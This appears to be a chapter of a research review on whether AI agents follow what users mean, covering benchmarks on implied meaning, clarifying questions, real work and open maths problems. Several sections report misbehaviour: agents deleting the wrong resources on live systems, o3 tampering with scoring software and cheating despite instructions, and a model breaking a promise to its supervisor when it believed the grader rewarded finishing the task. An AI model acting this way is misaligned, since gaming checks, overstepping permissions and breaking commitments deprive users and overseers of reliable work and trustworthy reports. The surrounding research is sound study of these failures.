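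van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, ask whether researchers should judge the model, the whole system or its environment. Malach and colleagues favour paying more attention to whole systems, since people now rarely use language models alone. For a customer who wants her flight changed, that is clearly right. It is less helpful for predicting what will happen when a tool breaks or the company replaces it, because then the result depends on how much of the judgement was the model's own. A direct test would be to make a familiar tool return wrong but believable results, and to count how often the model notices before it acts on them.

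## Do models do what was said or what was meant?

An agent can make every tool call correctly and still do the wrong job because it misunderstood what the user wanted. Suppose a manager tells her assistant to clear her Friday. A good assistant moves the meetings but keeps her hospital appointment, even though she never mentioned it. If he can't tell whether to move the client lunch too, he asks. An assistant whose bonus depended on how many appointments he cancelled might know what she meant and cancel everything anyway.

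Wiener compared machines to magic that grants a wish exactly as worded, but a wish can go wrong in three ways. The assistant who cancels the hospital appointment may have misunderstood what the manager meant, may have been unsure and not asked, or may have understood and done something else. Researchers have tested language models for all three failures.

### Reading between the lines

An implicature is linguists' term for a meaning that a speaker suggests without stating. If someone invites a friend to the pub and she replies that she has an exam at nine, she means no. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) tested whether models could tell if such replies meant yes or no. Models trained only to predict text got about 60 per cent right, compared with 86 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Some kinds of further training on instructions helped.

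*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) tested models and people on seven kinds of implied meaning and found that the largest models did well. When those models or people were wrong, they tended to choose the literal reading. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (Yue, Song and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 correctly answered 94 per cent of 200 questions about a Chinese sitcom, which the paper describes as human-level. Most of the other models tested scored between 20 and 60 per cent.

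Newer tests are harder. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, kept a question the same and changed the situation. For example, when a timid guest asks a host sitting beside an open window, "Don't you feel cold?", the guest probably wants the window closed. Models chose among five interpretations, each plausible in some situation. On 400 difficult examples, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67 per cent, while people averaged 88 per cent.

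Some of that gap comes from how Arai and Ren chose the examples. They kept only those on which at least four of five annotators agreed, so people's average could hardly have been below 80 per cent. They then picked the difficult examples partly because models and annotators had disagreed about them.

The two errors that they print as typical also don't fit the old description. In one, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks the child to turn the volume down. People took the request literally, but the model took it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. In the other, an older sibling offers to carry a younger one's heavy shopping, and the model interpreted this as "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A literal machine would have got the first example right. These models inferred a hidden meaning where there was none, which is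 as unhelpful in an assistant as being too literal.

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (*PILAPS*, November 2026) reported results for eight models in English and Chinese. The table gives some of the English scores, in per cent. The purpose-written items are short scenarios that researchers wrote for testing. The dialogue items include scenes from the comedy *The Big Bang Theory* and brief exchanges in the yes-or-no format of the 2022 test.

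| Model | Purpose-written items | All dialogue items | Yes-or-no replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 69.4 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.7 | 56.1 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.3 | 46.6 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.4 | 40.2 | 62.6 |

Gemini scored about the same on the yes-or-no replies as people did in 2022, while the other models were not much better than the models of that year. Every model did worse on dialogue than on the purpose-written items. Cao and colleagues compared the models with ten native speakers of each language on the longer dialogues, and the models' mistakes were more often literal readings than the speakers' were.

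These scores probably understate what the models can do, since Cao and colleagues turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning. Prompting also matters. Asking models to consider what the speaker was thinking reduced the share of their errors that were literal readings, while asking them to think step by step increased it slightly. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar effect from adding a summary of the philosopher Paul Grice's theory that listeners work out implied meanings by assuming the speaker is trying to cooperate. This raised accuracy by about 3 to 10 percentage points in every model tested. A summary of a theory can't supply much knowledge of how people talk, so the models must have had some knowledge that they weren't using.

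All of these tests are multiple choice, and the intended meaning is one of the options. An agent given a request has to work out the intended meaning itself, and sometimes the request doesn't contain enough information to do that.

### Asking when a detail is missing

Researchers test whether agents notice missing information by deleting a detail from a task that an agent can do. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI took tasks from three existing benchmarks and removed one or two details, such as which file to use or what counts as a top customer. They then ran agents on the altered tasks to see how much the deletions mattered. In the final set of 285 altered tasks, some deletions made agents fail every time, some made the outcome vary and some made no difference.

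Pu and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for asking the user a question. Another language model, which had the missing details, played the user. The table shows how often four models used the tool and the percentage of tasks they completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Tool-use tasks: asked | Completed without asking tool | Completed with it | Coding tasks: asked | Completed without asking tool | Completed with it |
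|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 42 | 74 | 81 | 69 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 39 | 71 | 11 | 79 | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 46 | 72 | 12 | 69 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 44 | 65 | 0 | 73 | 72 |

With all the details, these models had completed between 87 and 100 per cent of the tool-use tasks. Pu and colleagues selected tasks that leading models could do and deletions that often made them fail, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how models handle ordinary requests. The recovery is more informative because it shows that the models could usually do the work once they had the missing detail, and that they often obtained it by asking.

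Agents don't always need to ask about a missing detail. In 35 of the 100 coding tasks, they reliably worked it out themselves, for instance from the existing code. But asking raised GPT-5.2's score on the coding tasks by 22 percentage points, so the models that hardly ever asked probably did worse as a result. GPT-5.2 also asked too much. An automated judge found unnecessary questions in 38 per cent of the runs in which the model asked any.

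The models adjusted to how available the user was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when told in its instructions that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. As a sensible assistant would, it asked most often when the missing detail was essential and the user was waiting, and least often when the detail didn't matter and the user was busy.

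Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could cause more trouble than deleting it. Pu and colleagues observed that agents given a vague phrase often made a confident but wrong assumption, while a missing detail was easier to notice. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), an earlier test with software requests, also concluded that models struggle to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones.

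### Guessing on a live system

A wrong guess can do lasting damage when an agent manages servers and databases. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the production database and its backups.

The experiment used 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository. Each job had 32 versions of the instruction, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect only a contained system or a shared one. The system and the correct action stayed the same across all versions of a job. The experiment tested five combinations of model and harness, and the agent could run commands without a person's approval.

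When an instruction named its target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 68 per cent of the runs in which they acted. When the target could have been any of several objects, they did so in only 9 per cent of such runs and changed the wrong object in 75 per cent. They could have listed the candidates and asked which one the user meant, but they often picked one that seemed plausible.

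How often they asked depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek-V4 asked in 1.7 per cent of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5 per cent in Anthropic's own harness. The harness also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's harness but in 10.5 per cent in OpenCode, an independent harness, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do.

The agents acted almost as often on shared systems (64.0 per cent of runs) as on contained ones (65.5 per cent), even though the possible damage was greater. A careful engineer would hesitate much more before deleting something that other people depend on. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent has an obvious question to ask when the target is vague, but not when the action is only dangerous.

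Their abstract states that 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs crossed at least one boundary, but this is a share of the runs in which the agent acted. Of all runs, 27 to 46 per cent did. (Two of the three models were small, inexpensive ones, and some of the errors occurred even when the target was clear, so not every one was a bad guess.)

### The rule nobody mentioned

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to trust) or the constraints (such as which files the agent may not open) were made ambiguous or removed. Five models in four harnesses made three attempts at every version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

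The first three columns of figures give the percentage of runs that finished the task, kept to the original constraints, and did both.

| Version of the request | Finished | Kept constraints | Both | Both, if someone had answered questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
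| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as having failed. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated what answers would have achieved. Let J be 1 if a run succeeded and 0 if it didn't, let C be 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, and let F be the same agent's success rate on the complete version of the task. Each run then counts as

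(1 − C) × J + C × F

For example, if an agent asks a question and fails, but succeeds in two of three attempts at the complete version of the task, the run counts as two thirds of a success. This estimate assumes that the user's answer would supply everything that was missing.

On this estimate, answers would nearly triple the success rate when the goal was missing, but would hardly help when the constraints were missing. A missing goal is an obvious gap to ask about, but an unstated rule is not, so the agent finishes the job and breaks the rule. New employees also break rules nobody has told them, so it would be unfair to call the agents literal for failing to guess every one. However, some of the rules protected things like login credentials, which a careful employee might have left alone without being told.

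Agents in three of the four harnesses asked a question in only 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of the altered tasks. Agents in the fourth, NullClaw, did so in 26.6 per cent. Training can probably raise these rates. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge when a question is worth asking. The agent asked a question in response to 85.6 per cent of vague requests, and it correctly judged whether a request needed one 84 per cent of the time.

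Not asking the user a question is closely related to not calling a needed tool, since in many harnesses a question to the user is a tool call. Not asking doesn't show that the agent misread the words or ignored what it knew.

### Machines that chase points

Some systems do the wrong thing even when their instructions are complete, because training rewarded something slightly different. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in one place, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. This is an early example of reward hacking, also called specification gaming.

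The boat agent is an imperfect example of Wiener's magic, because it had no way of knowing that its designers intended anything and so can't have ignored their intention. Nobody had told it in words to win the race, and it had no idea what a race was. It did what the score rewarded because the score was all it had.

Language models can recognize what a user intended and still do something else. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 behaved on difficult programming tasks scored by software. In some runs, o3 obtained a high score without doing the work, for example by interfering with the scoring software or finding an answer stored in it. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted what the user intended, and it answered no every time.

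METR also added instructions to one task. Telling o3 to solve it the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. METR warns that o3 may have recognised the scenario as artificial.

The answers o3 gave afterwards are weak evidence of what it "knew" while working, because asking whether a plan fits the user's intention hints that it might not, and models' accounts of their own work are often unreliable. Its private reasoning during the tasks is better evidence. OpenAI let METR read some of it, and it contained the same plans o3 had described openly. The exploits in these cases were deliberate in the sense that o3 wrote out the plan before carrying it out. METR acknowledges that o3 may still have treated the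 tasks as a game in which unusual solutions were allowed.

This behaviour was rare on most tasks. An early version of o3 did it in 0.7 per cent of runs across one large set of tasks. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common in another set, where the model could often see exactly how the software would score it, and on one task it happened in every run. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more with a higher score, but METR knew of only one case of a person cheating in a similar way.

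Newer models have the same problem. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had evaluated in its standard harness, high enough to make the results hard to use. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR cautions that the prompt and the task's exact wording also affect how often models cheat.

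### Whose preferences does the model follow?

A model that acts to get a high score and one that acts to do what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the scoring rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader, the software that scores their answers in training. The researchers were from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

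The choice between single and double quotation marks illustrates the method. Programmers can put text in either kind, and the program works the same.

1. Write thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts which state that the grader prefers double quotation marks and that users prefer single ones. Train a copy of the model on them.
2. Write a second set with the preferences swapped, and train another copy on that.
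3. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks that mention neither preference.
4. Subtract the second copy's rate of double quotation marks from the first copy's.

If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 40 per cent, the difference is 30 percentage points in favour of the grader. A negative difference would mean that the model sided with users. (For their main results, the researchers converted the rates to a logarithmic scale, because a rate close to 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move.)

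The documents have to describe the grader's preference as conflicting with another party's. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models behaved as if the other parties shared it, so a model could adopt the grader's style to please users. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every case, but it had trouble with the model trained to please users.

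They then applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks but uncertain on others. Early and late versions differed little when the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, so training seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

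Another experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the job without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in per cent.

| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40 | 87 |
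| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24 | 9 |

The late version was more honest than the other version when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. In one run, it recalled in its reasoning that leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that its answers were usually scored on whether the tests passed, and it broke its commitment.

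The late version broke the promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so those documents didn't make it dishonest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty stopped it from breaking the promise most of the time.

These were unfinished versions of a 2025 model, and safety training might have changed the result. Or it might have changed only what the model believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues point out that their results on ordinary safety tests would look the same either way.

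### The genie that knows

These results bear on an old dispute about whether advanced AI would be dangerous because it misunderstood people. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a machine that can make any describable outcome happen. Its owner wants to save his mother from a burning building and asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The machine could satisfy this by blowing up the building, which would throw her out. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe with this machine, because a person's wish depends on a vast number of values that the wording leaves out.

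In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote an essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care" in response to the objection that a very intelligent machine would work out what its owner meant. He argued that programmers have to give a machine its goal before it is clever enough to understand them. If they state the goal badly, the machine may later understand exactly what they meant, but it will still pursue the goal they gave it. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* illustrates this view with a machine whose goal is to make humans happy and which puts everyone on a drug. The machine would continue even though it understood that nobody had wanted this.

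Ten years later GPT-4 could follow ordinary requests sensibly, and Matthew Barnett asked how this affected the argument. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* states that MIRI never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values. Barnett claimed that MIRI's writers had described both the difficulty of specifying what people value in a form a machine could use and the difficulty of making the machine pursue it. He thought GPT-4 had made the first look much easier, since anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a reasonable judgement of whether the outcome was good.

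Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from stating them openly. A machine that understood them might lie about them or say nothing, and its designers could not then use its knowledge. GPT-4 gave its judgements openly, so developers could in principle use them to define another machine's goal.

Barnett summarizes MIRI's reply as saying that the argument was always about getting AI to care about the right values, and that specifying those values was a tiny part of the problem. MIRI's earlier publications are good evidence for this. Its 2017 research agenda explained that a system clever enough to work out the intended goal would not necessarily pursue it, just as people who learn what sex evolved for don't give up contraception.

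But Barnett found evidence for his reading too. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares retold the story from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the story "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and blamed the flood first on everything that Mickey's stated objective left out. Bensinger's genie also goes wrong because somebody stated its goal badly. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early.

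Defenders of the older argument can also reply that judgement as good as an average person's may not be good enough. A powerful system that searches for the highest-rated outcome will tend to find outcomes that the judge rates too highly, just as models found the flaws in METR's scoring software.

The later evidence supports each side on a different point. Barnett was right that a model's knowledge of what people want would be easy to extract. When METR asked whether its plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered correctly, and developers already use one model to check another for cheating. But Barnett also wrote that GPT-4 "literally executes your intended instructions in practice", and this was less true of o3, at least on automatically scored tasks. On those tasks, o3 often acted against intentions it could identify, as Bensinger's title describes.

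o3 only partly resembles the case Bensinger had in mind, in which programmers wrote down a goal before the machine understood anything. Nobody wrote a goal into o3, and it already understood a great deal of language when reinforcement learning began to reward high scores. The results from Højmark and colleagues also raise a problem for Barnett's proposal. If a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks a grader wants, its judgements about good and bad outcomes may depend on that too, and developers could no longer assume that it states those judgements openly.

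### Different failures, different remedies

When an agent does the wrong thing, its developers can look for the cause by adding the missing information and running it again. If it then does the right thing, the problem was the instruction or how the agent understood it. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, completed 47 per cent of the tool-use tasks with missing details, and 78 per cent when it could ask for them. If the agent already has the information and a clearer instruction changes nothing, as when o3 was told not to cheat, better wording is unlikely to help, and developers have to change the scoring or the training.

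Some cases remain unclear even after such a check. One METR task allowed only a few basic operations, but models often used forbidden ones. This sometimes earned a high score, but METR couldn't tell whether the models were exploiting weak enforcement or had forgotten the rule. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said its exploit was what the user wanted, so it may have misunderstood.

The best models now rarely misunderstand a request by taking it too literally, as long as it contains enough information. Literalness also doesn't describe well what o3 did on METR's tasks, because o3 cheated even when told not to. The computer that Drucker called a moron, which does exactly what it is told, would have obeyed that order.

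## How do models perform on real work and open problems?

Researchers wrote nearly all the tests so far, and they usually knew the right answer in advance. Paid freelance jobs, such as editing a video, and unsolved problems provide evidence that controlled tests lack. Nobody designed the goals around what models can do, the work may take a person days, and a model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist.

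Real tasks and open problems don't come with a second version that has one detail changed, so it is hard to tell what a success depended on, and outsiders can seldom examine the model's internals. Companies are also more likely to announce the problems their models solve than the ones they fail to solve. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving any given problem and its developers try 300, they have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. That solution is still correct, and it refutes any claim that no machine could find it, but it gives little evidence of how the model will do on the next problem.

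### How METR measures long tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

To find the human times, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so two people who need two hours and eight hours give a task length of four. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

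p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model should complete 89 per cent of one-hour tasks, 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, 50 per cent of eight-hour tasks and 33 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. Someone who needs 80 per cent reliability could therefore use this model only for tasks that take a person two hours or less.

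GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third and sometimes completed the rest.

METR's typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A system with no record of its goal and progress would do badly at tasks like the debugging one, so long time horizons are evidence that models and their harnesses together have a task model. They don't show how much of the task model is inside the network.

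Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

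### How far to trust the hours

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. The January 2026 version of the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them. In the November version, most human times are estimates. Because few tasks were long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent interval around its twelve-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The results also depend on choices in the analysis, and some recent horizons fell by up to 20 per cent when METR corrected a modelling mistake in March.

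In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. If those time estimates were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. The growth rate is therefore much better established than the horizon of any single model.

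The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for models, while longer tasks got steadily harder. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

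*How to game the METR plot* objects that the original test had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps unintentionally.

The result may not carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and goals that software can check, and METR says an eight-hour task is one that would take eight hours for a newcomer, not for someone who knows the project. In 2025 METR gave an agent a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review.

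Companies have since found a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's chart. According to Faisal, models completed tasks 80 per cent of the time when the tasks were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. The forecasts were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

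These ratios don't measure an error by METR, because Naam inferred the longer figures from the models' scores on a general index of ability, and some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible or require knowledge the model doesn't have. Still, the direction is probably right. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

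### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as product animations, floor plans, games and data analysis. Half the projects took the freelancer more than about eleven hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare what it delivers with the freelancer's work. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would find its version at least as good.

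In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports success rates of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the early failures by cause, and many had more than one. Nearly half of the rejected work was complete but of poor quality, such as crude drawings made from basic shapes. More than a third had parts missing, such as a video that ended too soon. Some files were corrupt or empty. In some projects the pieces didn't match; for example, a house looked different in each view.

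An agent can understand a brief and still draw badly, so poor quality is weak evidence that it misunderstood the job. An empty file is stronger evidence, because someone keeping track of what the client needs would open the file before sending it. These explanations apply to agents from 2025, and Fable 5.2 may fail for other reasons.

At 41.3 per cent, most of the work would still disappoint the client. A second freelancer would presumably also fall short of the first on some projects, so the human score would be below 100 per cent, though probably well above 41. But memorised answers can't easily explain the rise since 2025, because an animation has to fit a particular client's files.

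### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. In a grid of 100 by 100 points, for example, we can pick a distance that occurs often and rescale the grid until that distance equals one.

| Distance in the grid | Steps that cover it | Pairs at that distance |
|---|---|---|
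| 1 | 1 straight | 19,800 |
| √5 | 1 across and 2 up | 38,808 |
| 5 | 5 straight, or 3 across and 4 up | 56,248 |
| √65 | 1 across and 8 up, or 4 across and 7 up | 72,144 |

(The steps can go in any direction, and "across" and "up" can change places.)

Larger grids contain distances that occur in more directions, so the number of pairs separated by such a distance grows slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of n points has many more such pairs. For every ε above zero, the number of pairs would be at most n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

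To disprove this conjecture, someone has to find one fixed ε and show that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has more than n^(1+ε) pairs. A computer can't do that by trying arrangements one by one, because it can check only finitely many values of n. A disproof needs a general construction and a proof that the construction works.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced a proof. This was the general-purpose reasoning model that Sébastien Bubeck defended to Quanta Magazine. Unlike Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, it worked without Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. People had posed the question 80 years earlier and made it famous, so the model didn't have to decide what was worth proving.

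### The cheapest network

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose four towns need a cable network, and the possible links cost 1 (A–B), 2 (B–C), 3 (A–C), 4 (C–D) and 5 (B–D). We can find the tree by taking the links in order of price and skipping any that joins towns already connected. We skip A–C and end up with A–B, B–C and C–D, for a total cost of 7.

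This always gives the cheapest network, but sorting m links by price takes time proportional to m log m. Computer scientists wanted a method that takes time proportional to m, the minimum possible, since just reading the prices takes that long. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan achieved this on average with an algorithm that makes random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came extremely close without randomness, with a running time of m multiplied by a function that grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any network a computer could store.

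On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that removes this last factor. Aaronson quotes them on his blog as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (the model 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They say they verified, simplified and clarified the result.

Somebody had to follow the proof, because running the program could not have confirmed the claim. Measuring running times could not distinguish an algorithm that takes time proportional to m from one that takes up to four times as long on the largest existing network. The three researchers also knew which problem was important and could recognise a correct solution, so this case shows more about what a model can contribute to experts' work than about what it would do without them.

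### What the proofs show about the models

Subbarao Kambhampati, the planning researcher, accepts the result on unit distances and told Quanta Magazine, "We are in wondrous times." But he disputes that the model reasoned its way to the proof. He still favours approximate retrieval as the explanation because, given how developers train language models, he thinks it would be easier for one to guess a solution than to describe real reasoning before it has one. He also complains that people in the field claim abilities for models because the claims may come true later, which he calls investment rather than science.

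Bubeck disagrees with him only about how the model found the proof. Bubeck thinks it reasoned as a person would. A valid proof can't settle that question, because it shows that each step follows from earlier ones, not how the model found them.

The proof challenges Kambhampati's hypothesis. The model can't have retrieved the whole proof, so it must at least have combined known ideas in a way that nobody had published, as many human proofs do. If retrieval can produce an answer that experts had missed for 80 years, calling it retrieval no longer gives much reason to expect failure on new problems. Kambhampati would have to specify which problems retrieval can't solve.

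Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, argued in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review that AI's recent mathematical results were less novel than they looked (Gebru and Bender, 2026). This may be true of some of them, but a proof can use familiar methods and still settle an open question.

Tal Linzen of New York University and Google told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Each of the two mathematical results is a single success, so neither is evidence of reliability.

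### Choosing between research proposals

Models do much worse when judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human specialists.

With 92 pairs, guessing would usually give a score between 40 and 60 per cent, so the best model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing, especially since it was the highest of several. In November Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models and found that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than guessing would on average, while two others scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). The sample is too small to show that models got worse, but there is no sign of improvement either, even though models went on solving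 open problems over the same months.

METR's November update included similar tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also designed new tests of AI for METR to use, but its staff didn't consider any of them useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so models may be getting better at this kind of judgement.

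### Do checkable goals explain the difference?

Software can score millions of attempts at mathematics or code during training, but a team may need a year to find out whether a single research proposal was any good. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures had sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, but warned that tasks that are harder to verify may not have seen the same speedup.

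This explanation fits the agent whose code passed the tests but failed human review, and the low scores on TASTE, but it fits the Remote Labor Index less well. The best score there rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months, even though no program can decide whether a client would accept an animation. Either skills learned on tasks that a program can check carry over to some work that it can't, or developers have found other ways to train for that work.

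Checkable goals also help while the model is working. Someone proving a theorem can test each step and start again when an approach fails, and a freelancer can at least compare a video with the brief. A person comparing two research proposals gets no such feedback. If this is the main reason for the gap, models should choose better if they can first try out each proposal on a small scale.

The scoring also exaggerates the contrast. A mathematician can discard a hundred failed proofs from a model and publish the one that works, whereas TASTE counts every choice a model makes. This compares models' best results in mathematics with their average results in judging research. A fairer comparison would include every open problem a model attempted.

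TASTE also doesn't show whether the models lack judgement or just disagree with the experts. Researchers could test this by taking pairs of proposals that teams later carried out and asking models that had not seen the results to pick the one that worked. If the models did well, their low scores on TASTE would mostly reflect disagreement with the experts. If they still scored close to chance, they would lack a kind of judgement that matters in research but that they have not yet needed for any proof.
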